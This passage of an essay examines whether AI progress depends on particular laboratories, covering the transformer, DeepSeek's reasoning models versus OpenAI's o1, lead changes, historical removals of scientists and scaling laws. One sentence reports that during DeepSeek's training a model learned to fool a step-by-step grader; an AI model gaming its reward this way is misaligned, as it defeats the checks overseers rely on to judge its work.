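The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM because two layers did worse at the sizes they tried, but Google's best translation system in 2016 was a deep LSTM. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

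A bigger omission is training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that combined the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Those models were also small, and the period starts after the transformer, so this doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* treats both a handful of changes that work better at scale and steady improvement in data as plausible explanations. Many teams can independently find ways to filter web pages more carefully, so to the extent that data drove progress, that progress didn't depend on any one team.

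### One large idea against many small ones

Converting savings into time makes it easier to compare the transformer with the small changes. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer without SwiGLU would have caught up in about six weeks, and one lacking both mixture of experts and all the small changes would have caught up in about eight months. A developer who still had only LSTMs in 2023 would have been more than four years behind.

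The transformer matters more than all the small changes together for judging whether progress in language models could easily have been slower. It had no known second inventor, and its substitute might have served for only a few years. RMSNorm had two inventors, but this matters little because the field would hardly have missed it.

The four-year figure assumes that nobody would have found the transformer or anything like it by 2023, so it is not a counterfactual delay. If somebody had published the transformer in 2019, developers would have switched and immediately received the full saving at 2019's scale. They would have lost two years of learning how to use it, but they wouldn't have stayed two years behind forever.

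Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that such a gap could not have lasted. The transformer's advantage grows as compute grows, so discovering the transformer takes less and less skill. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of a hundred instead of a thousand, and nobody could have overlooked that.

This argument is persuasive about 2026, but it assumes that compute would have kept growing. LSTMs gain less from extra compute and make poor use of parallel chips, so companies might have spent less on those chips, and the transformer's advantage would then have grown more slowly. Somebody also has to try the idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change that helps a lot at large scale can look modest at small scale, so researchers may drop it too early.

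In 2017, however, the advantage was already large and the test was cheap. Google's team trained each model on a single machine with eight graphics chips, and Peter Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Many universities could have afforded that. Since the parts had already been published, a rival was close and the experiment was affordable, a delay of a year or two seems more likely than a few weeks or a decade. This is a judgement, since nobody knows the discovery rate needed to calculate it.

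### Who made the advances

Google was first with about half of the ten changes in the table. Universities were first with Adam, the cosine schedule and RMSNorm, and a small Chinese company was first with rotary positions. Of the three safety-motivated laboratories, DeepMind was first with the Chinchilla balance, and OpenAI and Anthropic were first with none. Among the well-known simultaneous inventions, DeepMind was one of the discoverers of variational autoencoders, attention and speculative decoding. It published second each time, by between four and nine weeks, so all three would have been published just as early without it.

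Peter Barnett's list of 36 innovations looks much the same. He attributes 29 to industry and seven to universities. The list includes one from OpenAI (a way of training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text), one from DeepMind (the Chinchilla study) and none from Anthropic.

Anthropic's score means very little, because the company started in 2021 and only one of the ten changes in the table, the Chinchilla balance, clearly came after that. OpenAI's score is more informative. OpenAI opened in December 2015, the day after Kaiming He and colleagues posted their residual networks paper, so it was too late for most of the famous cases. But eight of the ten changes came later, and OpenAI was first with none of them. This gives little reason to think that language models would lack an essential component if OpenAI had never existed.

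But both lists are biased against these laboratories. Barnett looked only at what Meta and DeepSeek said they had used, and he warns that he misses innovations that closed companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues, and five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) used a separate dataset of innovations behind language models and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of them, a more favorable result for OpenAI than Barnett's.

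Both lists also cover only the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. They leave out learning from human feedback and reasoning models, and they give no credit for showing that a model as large as GPT-3 was worth paying for. That last omission matters because the advantage of Google's transformer grows with the compute used to train it. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and perhaps 352 at the much larger scale of 2023, and somebody had to decide to buy the extra compute.

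## Whether AI laboratories reinvent or copy

The techniques used in language models were mostly published in dated papers, so historians can check whether a second team had read the first team's work. The leading laboratories now publish much less, and people who consider them interchangeable usually point to how quickly they match each other's results. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and by January 2025 two Chinese companies had models about as good. Those companies could have taken OpenAI's place only if they would have developed such models without its example. If they were following OpenAI, the short gap shows only how quickly they could follow.

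### How results travel between laboratories

One laboratory's work can depend on another's in at least five ways:

- *Papers.* A team reads how a rival did something and does the same, as DeepSeek did with Meta's method of predicting several tokens at once.
- *Staff moves.* People who change jobs know which approaches worked at their old laboratory and which ones failed. The introduction to Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, mentions "constant recruiting raids" on his 500-person laboratory.
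- *Public demonstrations.* A company shows a product that does something new, and rivals learn that it can be done, even if the company explains nothing.
- *Outputs.* A rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation.
- *Shared suppliers and tests.* Laboratories buy the same chips, train on much the same web pages and aim at the same benchmarks.

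Shared suppliers and tests can lead companies to similar results at about the same time without any copying. If Nvidia ships a faster chip, several companies can afford a larger model in the same year. This is consistent with the claim that the companies are backups for one another, as long as the chip would have existed without the leader. The other four channels weaken that claim, because they would all have carried less if the leader had never existed.

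Hardly anyone has measured how much these channels matter. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, tried to do so for the engineers who write mobile-phone standards. Their companies meet about every two months, receive the same documents about the problems to solve, and then race to patent solutions. The standards body records who attends. Kang and Bekkers used a language model to score the similarity of about 64 million pairs of patents from 0 to 1. Pairs filed after the same meeting, when both companies had the same documents, scored 0.001 to 0.003 higher than other pairs. Pairs whose inventors had both attended the meeting scored about 0.02 higher.

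Both effects are small next to the average score of 0.61, but the effect of attending the meeting was roughly ten times that of having the documents. If AI research is similar, staff moves and conversations may spread more ideas than papers do. However, engineers who attend the same meeting probably work on the same narrow problems, which would make their patents similar even if they never spoke.

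The study also leaves open whether people with the same training tend to have the same ideas without any contact. Kang and Bekkers assume that all the engineers had a similar education and don't compare them with engineers who had a different one. They could not detect outright theft either.

### Why a demonstration is worth so much

A laboratory's hardest problem is often choosing which expensive idea to try. Suppose it has five plausible ways to improve its models, only one of them works, and each takes four months to test properly. Finding the one that works by testing them one at a time takes twelve months on average. If a rival succeeds first and the laboratory can tell which approach the rival used, it needs only four months.

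Now suppose that nobody has succeeded, but the laboratory has detailed instructions for all five approaches, which cut each test to three months. Finding the approach that works still takes nine months on average. In this invented example, learning *what* works saves eight months, compared with three for learning *how* to do it.

A demonstration also encourages people to keep trying. An approach that fails in a small test may succeed in a large one, but few managers will pay for the large test without a reason to expect success. Several companies built models as large as GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that such a model was useful. Keeping the method secret doesn't prevent this, because a company can't sell a product without revealing that it exists.

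### How reasoning models learn

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, often checking and correcting itself. OpenAI released the first, a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both came out on 20 January 2025.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain the training in detail. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They started with a language model that had only learned to predict text, gave it problems with known answers, and collected 16 attempts at each. For mathematics, a simple program compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned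 0. Each attempt then got a score relative to the others at the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 rewards. If four attempts are right, each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely, and limits how far the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

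Nobody taught the model how to reason, but over 10,400 training rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own steps.

DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. The finished R1 had further training, partly to make its reasoning readable, and scored 79.8% against 79.2% for o1. It beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

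### What the Chinese teams knew

*Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that OpenAI disclosed limited information about o1's training, though team members said they had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's announcement also included charts showing that o1 improved steadily with more training and more time to think, and a handful of complete examples of its reasoning. This information was valuable because it in effect told OpenAI's rivals which of the five approaches worked, though OpenAI hadn't told them how it calculated the rewards or what it had tried without success.

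DeepSeek seems to have worked out the details by itself. Its researchers published their reinforcement learning method in February 2024, seven months before o1. They designed it as a version of PPO that needed less compute. OpenAI researchers had published PPO in 2017, so even this part of the work built on OpenAI's research.

DeepSeek's failures are better evidence that it reinvented the method rather than copied it. The team tried using a model to grade each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step, and the model in training learned to fool the grader. They also tried a tree search like the one DeepMind had used for the board game Go, but there are far too many possible ways to continue a text. A team copying OpenAI's method would presumably have skipped any of these approaches that OpenAI had already rejected.

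*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly simple approach without tree search or step-by-step grading. The model scored 77.5% on AIME, and the team claims that it matches o1. The two Chinese teams may well have worked independently of each other, but both were following o1, much as the four groups that found the same knot formula in 1984 were all following Jones. That both teams finished on the same day shows that many people could follow o1, but leaves open who else would have made the original advance.

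On 28 January 2025, OpenAI's Mark Chen congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that its paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so he could judge whether the ideas were the same, but he was less able to judge whether DeepSeek had found them independently, because he was relying on DeepSeek's own paper. He also said "some of the core ideas", so there may have been others that DeepSeek missed or did not need.

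Guo and colleagues also showed that their method works without examples from o1. They applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's answers. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

DeepSeek's description of this experiment doesn't make clear whether the team ran it before o1 came out. If they did, that would be strong evidence that they were already on the right track. But the stated purpose was to ensure that the model had never seen such reasoning, and an experiment run after o1's release could also do that if it used a model older than o1.

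Another part of the paper suggests that the demonstration mattered. DeepSeek's first attempts, with two fairly small models, "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME. The team then succeeded with much larger models. One of these was apparently Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which came out a week after o1, so they took at least part of this step knowing that someone else had succeeded. They might have persisted anyway, but they would have had less reason to spend the money if they had seen only their own failures.

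### The case that DeepSeek copied OpenAI

DeepSeek was accused of training on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had proof of distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" for it but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025).

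DeepSeek certainly had a motive to copy, because distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, works very well. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after they trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1.

But o1, unlike R1, didn't show users its reasoning, as The Pragmatic Engineer observed when comparing them, so a rival could collect o1's final answers but not the long chains of working that led to them. R1-Zero also scored 77.9% on AIME before DeepSeek added any worked examples. If DeepSeek reported that score honestly, secretly copied examples in the later stages could have added only about two points.

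Copying could still have helped at an earlier stage. DeepSeek's researchers admit that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but write that they did not include these on purpose. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that they also deny training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, could not completely rule this out, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method was good enough without such examples.

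So OpenAI's complaint and Chen's compliment could both be right, since DeepSeek may have gained something from OpenAI's text and still have worked out the reasoning method for itself. On the public evidence, DeepSeek mostly invented R1's method independently, but OpenAI had already shown that the goal could be reached.

Later reasoning models are weaker evidence of independence, because DeepSeek published so much. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to September. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, as trained from scratch "without distillation from third-party models". If so, a company can now build a good reasoning model without copying anyone's outputs. But Microsoft still had access to other people's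 ideas, since it could read the R1 paper and had been OpenAI's closest commercial partner for years.

### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, provides a cleaner comparison. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems for 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models wrote ordinary mathematical proofs within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session.

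The problems were new, so neither model could have learned the answers from the other. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind announced its own on 21 July, which left Google DeepMind no time to build anything in response.

Neither company explained its method in much detail. OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning and in using more computation while answering, and said it had not built the model specially for the olympiad. Three former medallists graded the model's proofs. Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model that follows several lines of reasoning at once and then combines them. It had trained the model on proofs and other multi-step problems, and had given it a collection of good solutions and general advice about olympiad questions. The contest's coordinators graded Gemini's proofs. Both companies mentioned new reinforcement learning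 techniques, but outsiders can't tell whether they used the same ones.

The two-day gap between the announcements is weak evidence that the companies' models became good enough at the same time, because the organisers set the date of the contest. If one model had been good enough in April and the other only in July, the announcements would still have come out together. The equal scores are also weak evidence, because both models failed on the sixth problem, which was very hard, and any two systems that could solve every problem except that one would have tied.

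The companies also had a good deal in common before July. Both were building on the approach o1 had made famous, and Google had released its first reasoning model three months after o1. OpenAI knew that DeepMind had come within a point of a gold medal at the 2024 olympiad, with a system that wrote its proofs in a formal computer language. Each company had helped show the other that the goal was achievable.

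The result is still good evidence that each company was a backup for the other over a short period. If either had closed in the spring of 2025, the other would almost certainly have won gold that July. But if OpenAI had never existed, Google might not have won, because it might have started on reasoning models later or put its effort into formal proofs instead.

### Changes of lead up to September 2026

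Since then, companies have routinely released competing models close together. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in the lead. A company can't train and release a large model in response to a rival's within seven weeks, so the model that takes the lead must usually have been well under way before the rival's release. The changes of lead are therefore poor evidence of fast copying, at least from one release to the next.

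Changes in which company has the leading model aren't strong evidence of independent invention. A model that takes the lead in June may depend on ideas that its makers picked up from a rival the previous autumn. Companies with similar chips, data and published research will tend to produce similar models, and when the best few are nearly equal, a small improvement is enough to change the leader. Some companies may also hold back a finished model or rush one out because of what a rival is doing.

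Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, so neither can have been a copy of the other. Common inputs and deliberate timing are enough to explain the close release dates, which don't show how much each company had learned from the other's earlier models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a different case. Many of the best come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open-weight models have been four months behind the best models overall, about the same as the gap between o1 and R1. That is long enough to learn from a rival's release, collect its outputs and train on them, so fast copying could largely explain how they stay this close. But a company that worked everything out for itself with fewer chips might also stay about four months behind.

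Knowing how often the followers do something important first would help tell these explanations apart. A company that only copies can catch up with the leader but can't pass it. DeepSeek does more than copy, since it developed its own reinforcement learning method before o1 came out. The average lag can't show whether the other followers only copy, because a new idea and a successful imitation affect it in the same way.

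### What happens without the leader

Suppose a leader reaches some goal in January and a second company reaches it in May. The four-month gap doesn't show how much later the goal would have been reached without the leader, because that depends on whether the second company was working independently. If it was, it would still have reached the goal in May, four months later than the leader did. But if it started only when it saw the leader succeed, it might otherwise have taken another year to decide that the idea was worth trying, and then four months to do the work. The goal would then have been reached sixteen months late, or later still if the leader's success had also given the second company useful hints.

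Reasoning models are probably somewhere between reinvention and copying. Without o1, DeepSeek would still have had its reinforcement learning method, a strong language model by the end of 2024 and plenty of problems with checkable answers. Several larger companies had much the same things, and it seems very unlikely that all of them would have overlooked the idea for several years. But DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that it might have taken longer to try large ones, and nobody had released a reasoning model before OpenAI. A delay of four to 18 months seems reasonable, though that is a guess.

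The frequent changes of lead among AI companies are also only limited evidence that progress is overdetermined. If the leading company had shut down one day in 2026, a rival would probably have passed its best model within a couple of months. But rivals might have progressed more slowly if that company had never existed, because they would have lacked everything they learned from it.

Suppose four laboratories each test three new approaches a year, and all of them soon adopt whatever works. Each then benefits from twelve tests a year. If one of the laboratories had never existed and its staff had done something else, the other three would benefit from only nine. They would still be level with one another and might still swap the lead every seven weeks, but all three would progress more slowly.

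## What happened when scientists were removed or cut off

Multiples are only indirect evidence of what would have happened without a discoverer. Economists have looked for more direct evidence in cases where scientists died mid-career, governments dismissed them, or wars cut them off from foreign colleagues. They studied whether the scientists who remained made up for the loss. These studies mostly count papers and citations and don't date particular discoveries, so they can't show how many years later a discovery would have come.

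### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger. For each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, Azoulay and colleagues used PubMed software to find the papers closest to it in subject. The software compares keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations or collaborations. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the time the scientist died.

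Azoulay and colleagues measured how the flow of new papers in a subfield changed after a star died, relative to 31,142 subfields around papers by similar stars who were still alive. They chose comparison papers from the same journal and year, with about as many authors and citations, by stars of about the same age. They left out the stars' own papers so that the loss of those papers wouldn't count as a decline.

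After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Because co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The outsiders' papers were also unusually influential. The number that ranked among the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the less cited three-quarters hardly changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but used newer ideas and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. The overall increase in outsiders' papers was about 13% after a more highly cited star died and only 4% after a less cited one died.

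In the simple model of waiting, the other groups carry on at the same rate when one is removed, so removing a group always causes a delay. In these subfields, the others sped up. A field can therefore lose its leading scientist without slowing down, and it may find better ideas.

This doesn't show that the stars were dispensable. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their extra papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. The count also omits the papers the star would have written. All these scientists had already made their names, so their deaths can't show what biology would have been like if they had never entered it. However, the increase came mainly from the subfields of stars who died relatively young, so old scientists running out of ideas can't fully explain it.

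The co-authors' 20.7% decline covers only their work in the star's subfields. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites an earlier finding of a smaller decline across all subjects, in which collaborators of stars who died unexpectedly became 5% to 8% less productive. Many of the co-authors probably moved to other topics and kept publishing.

For AI, this suggests that the death or retirement of one famous researcher wouldn't delay the field for long if outsiders can afford to take over. In biomedicine they usually can, because they already have a laboratory and can apply for a grant. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the research. Training a frontier model is closer to particle physics in this respect than to running a yeast laboratory.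 In subfields with many large clinical trials, the most expensive kind of research in their data, Azoulay and colleagues found effects of similar size, but they had too few cases to be confident.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that expelled political opponents and people with at least one Jewish grandparent from public jobs, including university posts. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚 2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals, reports that between 13% and 18% of researchers at German universities lost their jobs within two years. Those dismissed included several Nobel laureates and were better than average as a group. Some departments lost more than half their researchers, while others in the same university lost nobody.

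This unevenness provides a comparison group. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists who kept their jobs but lost colleagues with those whose departments stayed intact. The published version reports no evidence that losing local colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive.

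By contrast, when an average scientist lost a co-author of average quality, his productivity fell by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. According to a summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of local faculty mattered a great deal to doctoral students, who didn't yet have a professional network outside their university.

So a professor could lose a colleague in the same department and carry on as before, but the department lost everything that colleague would have written. If a department of ten loses two scientists of average productivity, its output falls by a fifth even if the other eight don't slow down, and by more if the two were its best. The department may also find it harder to recruit. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, cite evidence that star scientists attract other good scientists to their universities.

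In a later study, described in the blog post *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. According to Iaria and colleagues, he found that people mattered more for scientific output than buildings and equipment did.

That ranking may not hold in frontier AI. A chemist in the 1930s needed far less equipment than someone who trains large models, and a brilliant AI researcher without chips can't test much.

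German output also doesn't measure how much the world lost, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated straight away and continued their research abroad. They rarely worked with their former colleagues in Germany again, however. Similarly, if OpenAI had never opened and its researchers had worked at Google, OpenAI's whole output would be missing, but the field would have lost much less. It would most likely have lost the teams that formed at OpenAI, since losing co-authors hurt scientists more than losing other colleagues.

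### A scientific world split by war

The First World War cut whole scientific communities off from one another. Before 1914, Harvard's library received a leading German chemistry journal about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and it was still around 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its former partners until 1926.

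Iaria and colleagues collected 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930 and sorted their references to recent work by whether the research came from the author's own country, friendly countries or the enemy side. After 1914, the share of references to enemy research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of 85%.

The 85% figure measures the change in the gap between citations of enemy research and citations of home research, so a rise in home citations makes it larger. For the most cited 1% of research, the same method gives a decline of 131%, although a share cannot fall by more than 100%. Citations of enemy research clearly fell a great deal, but probably by less than 85%.

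Scientists probably hadn't seen the enemy's new papers, rather than refusing to cite them, because they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before.

If the state of knowledge determined what scientists did next, the two sides should have continued along similar lines, since they had shared nearly everything up to 1914. Iaria and colleagues tested this with software that scores titles as similar when their words tend to appear in the same contexts. They compared each paper with the most similar recent paper from each group of countries. Similarity to papers from enemy countries fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home. It began to recover in the 1920s but didn't return to its pre-war level until 1930. Similarity to papers from friendly countries didn't change significantly.

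The war could have caused some of this divergence by giving the two sides different military problems, but leaving out chemists, who were the most involved in weapons research, hardly changed the result. Papers from neutral countries showed no such divergence. However, similarity between titles measures shared topics rather than shared discoveries, so two communities whose titles differ could still both make the few most important discoveries. The six isolated wartime groups of nuclear physicists had the same goal, and they derived the same formula.

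The effect on productivity is more relevant to AI laboratories. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied mostly on American research. Iaria and colleagues estimate that after 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. In general, scientists who had depended on the enemy's top research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents, with the largest losses among the most productive scientists.

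This is good evidence that researchers slow down when they can't see what the leaders elsewhere are doing. A frontier laboratory's rivals might have slowed down for the same reason if it had never existed. But 30% is too high an estimate for one company, because the war cut American biochemists off from an entire country that led their field, while Google without OpenAI could still have read everyone else's papers.

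### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War lasted much longer. Clancy draws on work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed and described how far mathematics in the two countries had diverged by then.

Andrei Kolmogorov produced important results in probability in Moscow from the 1930s and attracted talented students for the next four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem while still young and started a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than Borjas and Doran would have expected given how many of them there were. This suggests that the subjects flourished in Moscow partly because of the particular mathematicians who worked there.

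In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that a problem had stumped him for 20 years, though he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, he learned that Soviet researchers already knew a good deal about problems of that kind. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply once the two communities could communicate freely.

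These examples fit Clancy's estimate that someone else has a 2% to 3% chance each year of finding a missing idea. At that rate, if two groups were separated for forty years, 30% to 45% of the ideas one group found at the start would still be unknown to the other at the end. But two anecdotes can't confirm a rate, and these come from people explaining how much they had missed. Separated researchers also found some of the same ideas. For example, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently proved the same basic theorem about hard computing problems, and published it in 1971 and 1973.

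The separation was also incomplete, which affects the comparison in both directions. Some mathematicians may have found an idea in a translated journal, which would make the two countries' results look more alike than they would have in full isolation. Others may have avoided a subject because they knew Moscow was strong in it, and might have done more in it without the Soviet school.

Clancy also notes that neither the total number of papers nor citations to them changed much after the Soviet collapse. If decades of missing results had been holding American mathematics back badly, one might expect a bigger change when they arrived. A field can miss many good ideas and still find plenty to work on. This supports the view that AI progress is overdetermined more strongly if there are several ways to reach AGI than if it needs a particular idea.

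### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues base part of their case on the longest separations, which are between whole civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, they write, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids around public squares, currency, monumental stone buildings, the number zero, kings, nobles and tax officials. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and Kelly makes a similar argument.

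Spain didn't invent all of this itself. Europeans got zero from India through Arabic mathematics, for instance. Comparing the Old World with the Americas is fairer, and the parallels are still impressive. Farming, cities and writing appeared in both.

One objection is that Barnett and colleagues picked the similarities and left out the differences. The Spanish could cross oceans and fight wars on the other side of the world, and the Aztecs could not. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived, though people in the Old World had been doing it for around three thousand years. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have found no carts, perhaps because there were no horses or oxen to pull them. Like Gray with his telephone, they had the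 idea but little reason to develop it.

Differences in timing are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply this to AI. The earliest known writing in Mesoamerica is more than two thousand years younger than the earliest in Mesopotamia. Societies can converge on the same invention millennia apart, so the parallels support the view that somebody will eventually build a technology, but they don't show whether removing a company would move the date by five years.

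Many societies also never invented some very useful technologies. The bow was one of the most important weapons in history, but on one account it was invented only once, in southern Africa more than 70,000 years ago, and then passed from group to group, reaching Europe by about 40,000 years ago and Alaska by about 12,000 years ago. People in the Americas hunted for thousands of years without it, and Aboriginal Australians never adopted it.

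The archaeological evidence for a single inventor is thin. Wood and string rot, and the oldest surviving bows are only around ten thousand years old. For earlier periods archaeologists mostly have small stone points, some of which may have tipped light spears rather than arrows. They also can't tell from a series of dates whether the bow was invented once and spread or was invented several times. The argument for a single origin is that it requires fewer inventions, but it also requires the bow to have passed through a very long chain of peoples. Somebody may have invented an early bow elsewhere and abandoned it because it was worse than a good spear-thrower. Many archaeologists think the bow reached most of North America far later than 12,000 years ago.

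Still, people on two continents did without the bow for a very long time. In Australia, that may have been partly by choice, since people in the far north had contact with islanders who used bows. In the Americas, it looks more like nobody invented the bow for thousands of years. But a few scattered bands of hunters make discoveries much more slowly than thousands of researchers who read one another's papers daily, so the bow is also poor evidence about delays in modern AI.

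### Removing an organisation

A closer comparison for OpenAI or DeepMind would be a leading industrial laboratory that closed while its field was still advancing. Bell Labs is the natural candidate, but a 1956 antitrust settlement gave other companies the right to use its inventions without closing the laboratory. Its parent company, AT&T, agreed to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge, and Bell Labs kept its researchers, budget and unfinished projects.

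Opening patents can help other inventors. Iaria and colleagues cite a study which found that American inventors patented more in the 1930s, after the United States had forced the licensing of German patents following the First World War. These inventors were using the leader's work, so the finding is not evidence that inventors do better without the leader. A larger gain from access to that work implies a larger loss if nobody had done it. In AI, the equivalent is Google publishing the transformer or DeepSeek publishing its method for training reasoning models, rather than either company disappearing.

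The effect of removing a laboratory therefore has to be inferred from other kinds of removal, and it depends on what else is lost. If only the company disappears and its researchers work elsewhere, the German dismissals are the best guide, and the field might lose little beyond some productive teams. If the researchers and the money disappear too, the loss is larger. With four equally capable laboratories, losing one would make the average wait for an advance a third longer, unless the others sped up or a new one entered the field.

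The deaths of leading life scientists show that newcomers can make up for lost work, but there were a great many newcomers in those fields and they could start cheaply. Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, and an investor who would have backed OpenAI might have put the money into something other than AI. The newcomers' contribution in the life sciences also grew gradually, and Azoulay and colleagues report that it fully made up for the co-authors' lost papers five years after the death. A five-year delay would matter little to the history of biology, but it is about as long as the delays people have in mind when they argue over whether the safety-motivated laboratories brought AGI closer.

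## Whether repeated ideas fix the pace of AI

Even if every idea in AI had more than one potential inventor, the pace would still depend on who paid to try the ideas at full size. A full-size trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly spent before anyone knows whether the model is any good. Scaling is a good test case because several groups had published the idea before anyone spent heavily on it.

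### The same curve at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its developers add data, compute or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for such laws at the Chinese search company Baidu. They took good existing models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and divided the training data into portions, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion they searched for the model size that worked best. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

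error = α × m^(−β)

Here *m* is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants that depend on the task. Theory had predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data when β is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07. Language modelling was near the lower end of this range. They still recommended scaling as a safer route to progress than new designs, which they thought often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

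In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), mostly at MIT, published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They combined data and model size in one formula. Leaving out a correction for very small models, it is:

error = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

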